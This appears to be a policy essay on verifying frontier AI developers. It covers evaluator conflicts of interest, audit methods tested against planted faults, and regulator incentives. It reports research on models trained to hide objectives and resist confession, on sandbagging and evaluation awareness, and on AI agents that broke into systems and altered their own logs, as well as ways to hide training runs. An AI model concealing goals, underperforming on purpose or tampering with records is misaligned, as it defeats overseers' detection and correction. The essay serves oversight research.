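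**Mandatory insurance.** AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would have a financial reason to check safety carefully, even though developers paid their premiums, because an insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would have to pay for the resulting harm. Competition would still push prices down, but an insurer that won customers by checking badly would risk its own capital.

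Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price this risk until the law settles who is liable when AI causes harm. Legislators could write those rules alongside the insurance requirement, and Hadfield and Freedman accept that much of the framework already exists in the general duty to take reasonable care. The size of the worst harms is a harder problem, because an insurer can't lose more than its policy limit or its capital and so has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that. It might also collect premiums for years before anyone learned that its checks were poor. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than catastrophes such as a bioweapons attack.

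### Who funds today's AI evaluators?

For now, most outside assessors are nonprofits working by invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would also exclude organisations that do other significant business with the developer, a requirement that may be harder for a large consulting firm to meet than for a small nonprofit.

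METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has taken no funding from the companies themselves. Barnes earlier described a looser rule: employees could donate if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. But METR still uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the developers' models) for its general research as well as its evaluations. A developer could make METR's next project much more expensive by withdrawing this access. A regulator could remove this influence by paying for the computing, or by requiring every developer to supply a fixed amount to any qualified evaluator.

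Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, has closer financial ties to the industry. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from Anthropic employees supplied 32 percent of its revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6 percent. The gifts came without restrictions, and Transluce has done no paid evaluations. Even so, it now assesses OpenAI after receiving almost a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of a direct competitor. The figures count only donations from people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would leave out a former employee who still held a lot of shares.

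Other ties are less direct. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps connections among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, AI companies and the charities that fund much of this work. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among all three. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman invites readers to apply that test to an imaginary oil-industry evaluator funded by a charity whose donors own shares in BP and Shell.

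The comparison is useful, but the bias could run in either direction. Many of these charities fund evaluators because they fear catastrophic AI, and they might welcome alarming findings. Personal ties may matter as much as money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were bound by the independence rules for accountants.

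### Does AEF-1 protect independence?

The White House accord requires independent assessments but doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified or explain how to handle conflicts, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's company sells such assessments and would probably benefit from formal qualifications, but the accord does omit these points. Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum (Transluce, *Governance*), and METR staff contributed to the standard (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025).

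AEF-1 says the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. A checklist includes specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the question about simultaneous employment is too narrow. It misses people who have just left the developer, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. During METR's work at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR still correctly answered "No" to the question. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

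METR disclosed the job talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover job talks, but its checklist doesn't include them, so a regulator who relied on the checklist would miss them. Disclosure also doesn't remove the temptation to please a future employer.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't prohibit it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have stricter rules for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with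 ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

The complaint that AEF-1 can't deal with future access is harder to address, because evaluators would still need another invitation unless they had a legal right of access. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A rule requiring large donors to declare those stakes could fix this.

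Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling these evaluations "clearly captured". The examples show ties that the checklist misses, but they don't show that any tie changed a finding. Duflo and colleagues sent someone else to repeat the auditors' measurements, which let them prove that the auditors' reports were biased. A regulator could likewise have someone else repeat a random sample of AI evaluators' tests.

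A regulator could set rules on job offers without waiting for that evidence. It could require assessors to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and immediately stop work on that developer. It could also bar assessors from joining a developer for a year after assessing it. A ban would make assessors, who are already scarce, even harder to recruit, so the regulator might limit it to those with employee-like access and pay them for part of the year.

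## What happens when verification methods are tested against each other?

To learn whether one verification method finds more than another, a regulator has to try both on the same model, preferably one with a deliberately planted fault. Having a second team repeat an auditor's test only shows whether the first team did the work honestly. Few researchers have compared methods this way on AI models.

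### Four teams and one hidden goal

The closest thing to a controlled comparison took place at Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal its users would not want, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The goal concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on generated documents describing 52 supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and not to reveal its goal when asked. The model also exploited flaws described only in the documents, so it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models as well as some specific habits.

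Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden goal, without being told what it was. Three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, and it failed. Between them, the successful teams tried unusual prompts, searched the data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that a person can often interpret.

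The training data was especially useful because it included a document explaining the flaw. A team that noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could find that document by searching the data for "chocolate". When a model picks up a bad goal by accident, its training data is unlikely to include such a clear explanation, so the exercise probably overstates what data review can do.

The exercise also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. It can't rule out luck either. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with API access. With three teams at each level of access, a perfect split would happen by chance only one time in twenty. Even then, the result would cover only one fault in one model, and a method that finds a hidden goal may be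 poor at finding a backdoor.

Black-box testers also struggled in a later exercise at AISI, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The planted fault was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and black-box access was not enough to identify the models doing it.

### The argument over black-box audits

Researchers were already debating access before these exercises. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for letting auditors look inside a model. White-box access lets auditors design stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and retrain a copy to see what it is capable of. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the training data, documentation and other information about how the developer built the model.

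*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests work on any model regardless of its internal design, and they avoid some of the risks of giving outsiders deeper access. The paper also argues that the results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice, but evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, has made that harder to assume.

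Both positions are reasonable, and neither treats document review as enough. To choose between levels of access, a regulator would need to know how often auditors succeed with each one across many different faults.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test verification methods against each other. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

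Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using a stronger method on half of them.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 did the auditing. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every model, for a total of nearly 12,000 runs. Human teams couldn't have done this, because people can't retake a test once they know the answer.

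| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
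| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a message. It can also write what the user might say next, which may expose things it learned not to reveal in its own answers. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The helper model made these tools effective by generating many varied prompts.

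All three tools count as black-box, but ordinary chat products don't usually allow them, so a verifier would have to ask the developer for a less restricted API. A regulator that grants "black-box access" without specifying that kind of API could end up with the 35 percent version.

White-box tools gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty, which changes the model's internal activity, was the most harmful. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time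 investigating them.

How a model was trained affected the agent's success rate at least as much as which tool it used. Across tools, the agent found an average of 51.3 percent of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A regulator cannot know which group's behaviours a fault in a real frontier model would resemble.

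Some tools were still very good at finding particular behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In tests of one such model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in plain language. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had a model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. Following this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs.

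AuditBench doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because the agent sometimes had good evidence and failed to use it. In one case, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to impossible programming problems. A white-box tool pointed to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Far more capable agents exist now, and they might make better use of the same access.

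The benchmark's design also limits what a regulator can conclude from its results. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to look for one, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a fault in a sound model. Allowing ten guesses per run is also generous, since a regulator can't act on a list of ten possible faults when at most one is real. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

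None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups let the agent search the training data or resembled working inside a company. AuditBench therefore does not show whether the successful teams at Anthropic benefited more from access to the data or to the weights.

### What a careful reader can learn from documents

Document review is the cheapest form of verification, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of its value. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It claims, for example, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered the right threats.

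Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

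This finding is useful and required no testing. A company can support a correct conclusion with a weak argument, and a careful reader can judge the two separately. The finding also limits how long a regulator can rely on the conclusion. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm, the regulator should expect to need better evidence for more capable ones.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Illinois officials could likewise judge a developer too favourably if they receive only a redacted copy of an audit.

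Evidence from outside a report can also help the developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed after considering other evidence. A regulator with only the report might have raised a false alarm.

Even with an unredacted report, a reader has to trust that the company collected the facts properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard collecting them can be. In July, the company disclosed three break-ins by its models after searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in,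 from January.

A reviewer of the July disclosure would have been unlikely to notice that a set of transcripts was missing. METR didn't find the fourth incident either, but preparing evidence for an outside investigator led Anthropic to find it. Requests for raw records can therefore be useful even before anyone reads the records.

A verifier can also question a developer's staff without embedding an inspector. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. This costs far less than a long placement and lets a reviewer ask about gaps in the report's argument.

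METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research and development, and it questioned whether the models were still below a warning threshold. The extra access may not be the reason for that doubt, because METR's two reviews of the August report dealt with different questions. A fair comparison would have two teams review the same section, one with only the report and the other with fuller access.

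### How a regulator could compare methods

The most direct way to compare the methods is to plant faults and count how many each one finds. Airport security services use a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The regulator could plant a hidden behaviour in a copy of a model for red-teamers to find, and hide documents from a forbidden source in a dataset for data reviewers. To test embedded assessors, it could have a trusted manager leave a harmless AI agent off the monitoring system.

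The regulator would need to plant many faults to compare methods reliably. A verifier that finds 8 out of 10 could have a true detection probability anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The regulator would need about 80 faults per method to have a good chance of distinguishing a method that finds 80 percent of faults from one that finds 60 percent. It would also need some models without planted faults, to measure false alarms.

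AuditBench shows that planting small faults in open models takes fairly few resources. Planting them in a frontier model would require the developer's help and computing power, and someone would have to make sure the faulty copy never reached customers. Faults in company records are easy to create, but each one needs a manager who can keep it secret and remove it afterwards. The main weakness of these tests is realism, because a method that is good at finding the faults people know how to plant may still miss the ones that matter.

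A regulator can also learn from faults that nobody planted by giving two teams the same model and keeping their findings secret from each other. Suppose red-teamers find 20 faults, data reviewers find 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The red-teamers found 10 of the reviewers' 15, so their detection probability is roughly two-thirds. If their 20 faults are two-thirds of the total, there are about 30:

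total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two teams found 25 different faults between them, so about five probably remain undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The calculation assumes that finding a fault with one method doesn't make the other method more or less likely to find it. If some faults are easy to find with either method, their lists of faults overlap too much and the estimate of how many remain is too low. If the methods look for different things, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. This is a serious problem for data review and red-teaming, which often cover different kinds of faults. The regulator also has to pay for two audits. It needs several teams per method, because otherwise it may mistake a good team for a good method.

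Random assignment can help test methods that nobody can use twice on the same object, such as an on-site visit that prompts staff to fix problems. Randomising whole companies would be nearly useless because there are so few of them.

A regulator would do better to randomise within companies. Each quarter, it could draw 20 internal AI systems at each developer, assign half to on-site inspection and half to document review, and then have a separate team examine all 20 thoroughly to find what each method missed. This would be expensive, and staff might apply lessons from an inspected system to the others. It would also work only for fairly common violations, such as agents without monitoring, because 20 systems are too few to reveal much about rare ones.

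The regulator's own archive is the least expensive source of evidence. When an incident comes to light, officials can check which earlier audits of the same system should have found the problem. To calculate a failure rate, they need to keep every clean report, including those that no incident has contradicted. Each report also has to state exactly what the verifier examined, or the verifier can later say that the problem was outside its scope.

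Incidents that surface later are an incomplete check, because nobody counts the ones that stay hidden. After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

It is reassuring that the wider search found all four known incidents again, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the search works. Anthropic could have planted a few hundred invented break-ins among the transcripts and counted how many the search found.

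### Which rewards keep verifiers alert?

Once a regulator can measure how well violations are detected, it can pay for detection. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study which payments would make a regulatory market work, and found that a reward for every violation caught would not.

In the model, each private verifier first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. Good verifiers catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time in the main example, and poor ones never do. AI companies see which kind of verifier they face, then decide whether to take safety precautions, which slow them down in a race for a valuable market. If a verifier catches an unsafe company, that company has to slow down.

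Bova and colleagues compare two payment rules. Under a "bounty", the government pays a verifier only for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays every verifier but takes the money back if it discovers that the verifier missed a violation.

Suppose good verification costs one unit more than poor verification, and the government payment is 1.2 units. Companies behave safely under a good verifier and cut corners under a poor one. The verifier's profit is then:

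| Payment rule | Good verifier | Poor verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1, because it has nothing to catch | 0, because it catches nothing |
| Vigilant | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0, because it loses the payment |

Under the bounty, a good verifier earns nothing because it deters violations, so it stops investing. Companies then cut corners, and the verifier, now doing poor work, doesn't notice. The vigilant rule rewards deterrence, so good verification is profitable as long as the government payment exceeds its extra cost.

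To study changes over time, Bova and colleagues simulated 50 verifiers and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is doing best. Bounties had almost no effect on either group. Vigilant payments led many, but not all, verifiers to invest. If companies become safe out of habit, a verifier can save money by reducing its effort without losing its payment, and some companies eventually start cutting corners again.

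A reputation system can unintentionally work like a bounty. If verifiers win business by exposing violations, they have a motive to exaggerate them and little to gain from preventing them. A regulator could create this problem if it ranked red-teaming firms by the number of jailbreaks they found.

Bova and colleagues also warn against paying too much. In their model, society sometimes benefits when a company skips precautions, because the risk is small and the product arrives sooner. Very strict verification would prevent this. The concern fades, and larger payments become worthwhile, when an accident would do great harm to people outside the company, as is the case with catastrophic AI risks.

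The model assumes 50 companies, far more than frontier AI has, and real companies may misjudge how good their verifier is. The basic calculation also omits collusion and the fees that companies pay. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more for a verifier they think will be lenient, so a government would also have to offer enough to outweigh those higher fees.

The assumption that matters most is that the government finds out when a verifier misses something. Suppose it discovers only a fraction q of missed violations. A poor verifier then keeps its payment, g, in the remaining cases, so its expected profit is (1 − q)g. A good verifier earns g − 1. Investing pays only if:

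g − 1 > (1 − q)g, which means g > 1/q

If the government discovers every missed violation, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good verification. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed ten times that cost. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently.

The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke licences works in a similar way, but when catastrophes are rare, the government might not discover a verifier's mistake for years. Planted faults would shorten the wait, because the government would know about every one that a verifier missed. They would have to be indistinguishable from real faults, or verifiers could earn the payment by finding only the planted ones.

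## Which method suits which risk?

No regulator has yet planted enough faults in AI systems to know how often each method finds them, so regulators have to match methods to risks on weaker evidence. The table shows which method to fund first and which to add next. In the last column, "experiment" means researchers tested the method under controlled conditions, and "case" means it worked or failed in a documented instance. "Reasoning" means the match is based only on what the method lets a verifier see.

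| Risk | Best first method | Best second method | What both miss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or cyber attacks | Red-teaming with safeguards off | Training-data review for biology, another red team for cyber | Abilities that appear only with better tools or more attempts | Cases, plus an experiment on small models |
| Weak safeguards | Red-teaming with safeguards on | Embedded assessment | Attacks that nobody has invented yet | Cases |
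| Illegal or poisoned data | Training-data review | Embedded assessment | A few well-disguised documents | A case for illegal images, reasoning for poisoned text |
| Hidden objectives | Red-teaming through a less restricted API | Training-data review | Goals that the model conceals and no document describes | Experiments with planted goals |
| Unsafe internal use | Embedded assessment | Red-teaming of monitoring and containment | Agents that leave no reliable logs | Cases |
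| Theft of the model | Security test | Embedded assessment | A trusted insider, or a thief with far more resources than the testers | Reasoning |
| Discrimination | Comparing outputs across groups | Training-data review | What people do with the outputs | Cases |
| False reporting | Repeating a sample of the developer's tests | Embedded assessment | Records that the developer never shows | An experiment in another industry |
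| Undeclared training | Hardware and data-centre checks | Protected reports from staff | Small runs, and runs on chips abroad | Reasoning, plus tests of some tools |

### Risks that show in a model's answers

To find out whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, a verifier has to try to get that help, with the safeguards off and good tools attached. AISI's tests on simulated networks show that this can work for hacking. For biology, training-data review is a useful addition, because filtering worked on small models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. But a clean dataset doesn't rule out the risk if the model can search the web. Filtering looks less promising against cyberattacks, since breaking into software takes much the same knowledge as writing it. The money would probably be better spent there on another red team that hasn't seen the earlier results.

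Testers should then attack the model with its safeguards back on. Finding no failures would be weak evidence of safety, since even 300 refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent. But skilled testers can find weaknesses, as AISI did when it broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round. An embedded assessor is the best addition because they could check whether filters are switched on in every channel. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the filter was off.

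Discrimination also shows in a model's outputs, but a verifier finds it by comparing many ordinary outputs rather than searching for a single very harmful one. Suppose a model that screens job applications shortlists 50 percent of men and 45 percent of equally qualified women. Testing about 1,600 applications from each group would give a roughly 80 percent chance of detecting that gap. Few other AI risks are common enough to measure with a sample this small.

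A July 2026 analysis of SB 813 by the California Assembly's privacy committee describes two cases in which outsiders found bias by examining a system's outputs. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, gave Black people worse scores than white people with similar records. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, which Twitter later confirmed.

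Data review may then explain the gap, for instance by showing that the model learned from very few examples of one group. Neither method settles whether the gap is unlawful. Hadfield and Clark point out that the statistical measures of bias in an international standard are controversial, and that elsewhere in the economy judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination. A verifier should report the size of the gap and leave that decision to them.

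### Risks that begin in training

Thiel's search of LAION-5B shows that data review can find illegal images. An embedded assessor can find out what the files don't record, such as who supplied the contractors' data and whether anyone checked it. Poisoned text is much harder to find, because a random sample will probably miss it and a software search works only if the reviewer can guess what the attacker wrote.

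The evidence on hidden objectives comes from experiments. In Anthropic's exercise, only the teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but in AuditBench an AI agent succeeded more often than not through a less restricted API. Red-teaming should come first because a data reviewer needs to know what to search for. For example, a reviewer would have no reason to search a dataset for "chocolate" before seeing the model produce an odd recipe.

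A reviewer of a real model's training data would mostly look for practice tasks that rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, the reviewer may never see the misbehaviour that would point to those tasks.

### Risks inside the company

Embedded assessment suits the risk of unsafe internal use because that risk depends on permissions, monitoring and staff as much as on the model. The Hugging Face investigation and METR's work at Anthropic both revealed problems that no pre-release test would have covered, but a regulator can't judge from two cases how often assessors miss such problems. An assessor who reads logs should also test the monitoring by attacking it, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had altered their own records.

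The best evidence on false reporting comes from the factories in Gujarat, though factories are very different from AI developers. Repeat measurements there were one of several changes that together sharply reduced false reports. An AI verifier could rerun a sample of the developer's own safety tests to check that the results match its report, which Brundage and colleagues include in their proposals for audits.

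Repeating a test also can't reveal an incident that the report leaves out. To find one, the verifier needs raw records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as established auditing standards allow. A developer would then gain less by withholding a bad record.

### Theft of the model

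Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. None of the three main methods directly tests whether someone could steal the weights, but a security test does. The testers agree on a target and rules with the developer, then try to reach the weights. They might trick an employee into revealing a password, look for a badly configured server, or start from an ordinary employee's account to see how far a bribed member of staff could get.

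Testers could try to copy out a harmless file the same size as the real weights and record whether anyone notices. A frontier model can take up terabytes, which may make copying it somewhat easier to detect. The developer's own AI agents also count as possible thieves, since OpenAI's agents compromised the company's systems after the attack on Hugging Face.

An embedded assessor could check who has permission to copy the weights and how quickly that permission ends when someone leaves. Charnock and colleagues list the protection of weights as a possible extension of embedded assessment, but the assessments so far have focused on other matters, so the case for using the method here rests on reasoning rather than experience. A clean security test, like a clean red-team result, doesn't rule out a successful attack, because a foreign intelligence service can spend far more time and money than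 the testers did.

### Undeclared training

Red-teamers and data reviewers can examine only the models and datasets that a developer discloses. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for months, so a verifier can look for those to find an undisclosed run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this search into two tasks. The verifier has to account for everything known data centres are doing, then make sure there are no hidden ones. For known data centres, the developer declares its computing jobs. The verifier repeats parts of them on trusted machines to check that they needed as much computing as the developer claimed, and compares the declared total with an estimate from power meters or other sensors. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70 percent of the estimated computing, the developer would have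 to explain the rest.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks for agreements between rival states, where each side may try hard to cheat. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress, while the checks that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

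A regulator overseeing companies under its own law has an easier job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are, and several that suit a domestic regulator already work. Cloud companies keep billing records of which customers used which chips and for how long. Electricity use roughly indicates the scale of a data centre's work, and inspectors can visit the building. In tests on cooperative systems, software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, using signals such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work.

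There are several ways to escape these checks:

- A developer can train on its own machines, which no cloud company bills for.
- It can split a run among several cloud companies. One analysis found that the training of BLOOM, an open model, could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate smaller jobs.
- It can train a large model that it never releases, then use that model to teach a smaller one that stays below the legal threshold.

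Requiring cloud companies to share running totals for each customer would make splitting harder. Inspecting the developer's own data centres would help with its private machines. The regulator would have to count computing for models the developer never releases, as well as for those it sells, to catch the hidden teacher model.

Chips that count and report their own operations would in principle close more of these gaps. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that could report how much computing and what data a run used, while protecting the developer's secrets. They list resistance to tampering as an open problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The paper advises governments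 to fund this research but not to write laws that assume the chips already exist.

Another proposal, from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to record a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. This would give verifiers raw evidence of what the chips had done, but someone would still have to decide whether the work was allowed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for such tools, because governments already want to know where restricted chips end up.

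Similar checks could cover the use of finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers 20 mechanisms for this and finds that a domestic regulator could use 16 of them. The other four don't exist yet. A determined company could still run its models in another country instead.

Checking hardware doesn't help much with small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Hardware checks can support a rule that developers must report every large training run, but not one that they must report every risky idea they try.

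### Protected reports from staff

Employees can tell a regulator that a record is missing, a test result is false or a data centre is running something that nobody declared. They are most useful against deliberate deception, because someone at the company has to know about it, and less useful against honest mistakes. For example, nobody could have reported Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms without first noticing that the filter was off.

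Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 23 percent. If 50 know, it is about 92 percent. A training run that needs dozens of engineers is therefore harder to hide than a change that two people make to a spreadsheet.

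In practice, the chances that each employee will speak up aren't independent. If a company fires one employee for talking to outsiders, the others become less likely to speak. Staff therefore need legal protection against retaliation and a way to reach the regulator without the company's knowledge, which OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors don't guarantee.

Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would earn an employee $100,000 to $300,000, which is unlikely to persuade someone who could lose a highly paid job and valuable shares. The larger penalties in the FRONTIER Act would make rewards far more attractive. But rewards also give people a reason to exaggerate, so the regulator would have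 to check each report.

Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different parts of the company regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A regulator could require the same signatures on a list of training runs. Falsifying the list would then take more accomplices, and each signatory would have a personal reason to ask questions before signing.

### What several methods find together

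Suppose that a developer breaks a rule, and that red-teaming has a 60 percent chance of detecting the violation, data review 30 percent and embedded assessment 50 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the methods' errors are independent, the chance that all three miss is:

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14

Together, red-teaming, data review and embedded assessment would detect the violation 86 percent of the time. But if data review and embedded assessment find only violations that red-teaming would also have found, the detection rate stays at 60 percent, and the regulator pays for two extra methods without detecting more violations.

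This could happen if all three verifiers rely on the same list of channels from the developer. If the list omits the feedback platforms, the red-teamer won't attack them, the reviewer won't ask for their data, and the assessor may not think to visit the team that runs them. Shared tools can cause the same problem. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the Hugging Face investigation relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If that family tends to miss a certain kind of misconduct, the investigators' model might too.

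Methods can also miss different violations, which makes them more useful together. If data review caught only violations that red-teaming misses, the two methods would together catch 90 percent, more than the 80 percent that red-teaming and embedded assessment would catch if their errors were independent. A regulator should therefore choose an additional method for the violations it catches that the others miss, even if it catches fewer overall.

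### Making cheating unprofitable

A company that weighs only money will comply if the expected penalty is larger than what it would gain by cheating. If p is the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain, the condition is:

p × F > G

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. To outweigh that gain, the penalty would have to exceed about $116 million if the chance of detection were 86 percent, or about $167 million if it were 60 percent. These numbers are also illustrative. But SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which could not outweigh a larger gain even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover would be $600 million. With a 60 percent chance of detection, that would outweigh a gain of up to $360 million.

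Strictly, p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation, proves it and imposes the penalty. A redacted audit report or a vague duty can therefore weaken deterrence even if the verifier's tests are excellent.

Besides imposing fines, regulators could deter cheating by forcing a company that gets caught to slow down, as in the model by Bova and colleagues. This penalty takes away the lead that the company was cheating to get, so it grows with the value of that lead. The EU's power to restrict or withdraw an AI model could work in a similar way.

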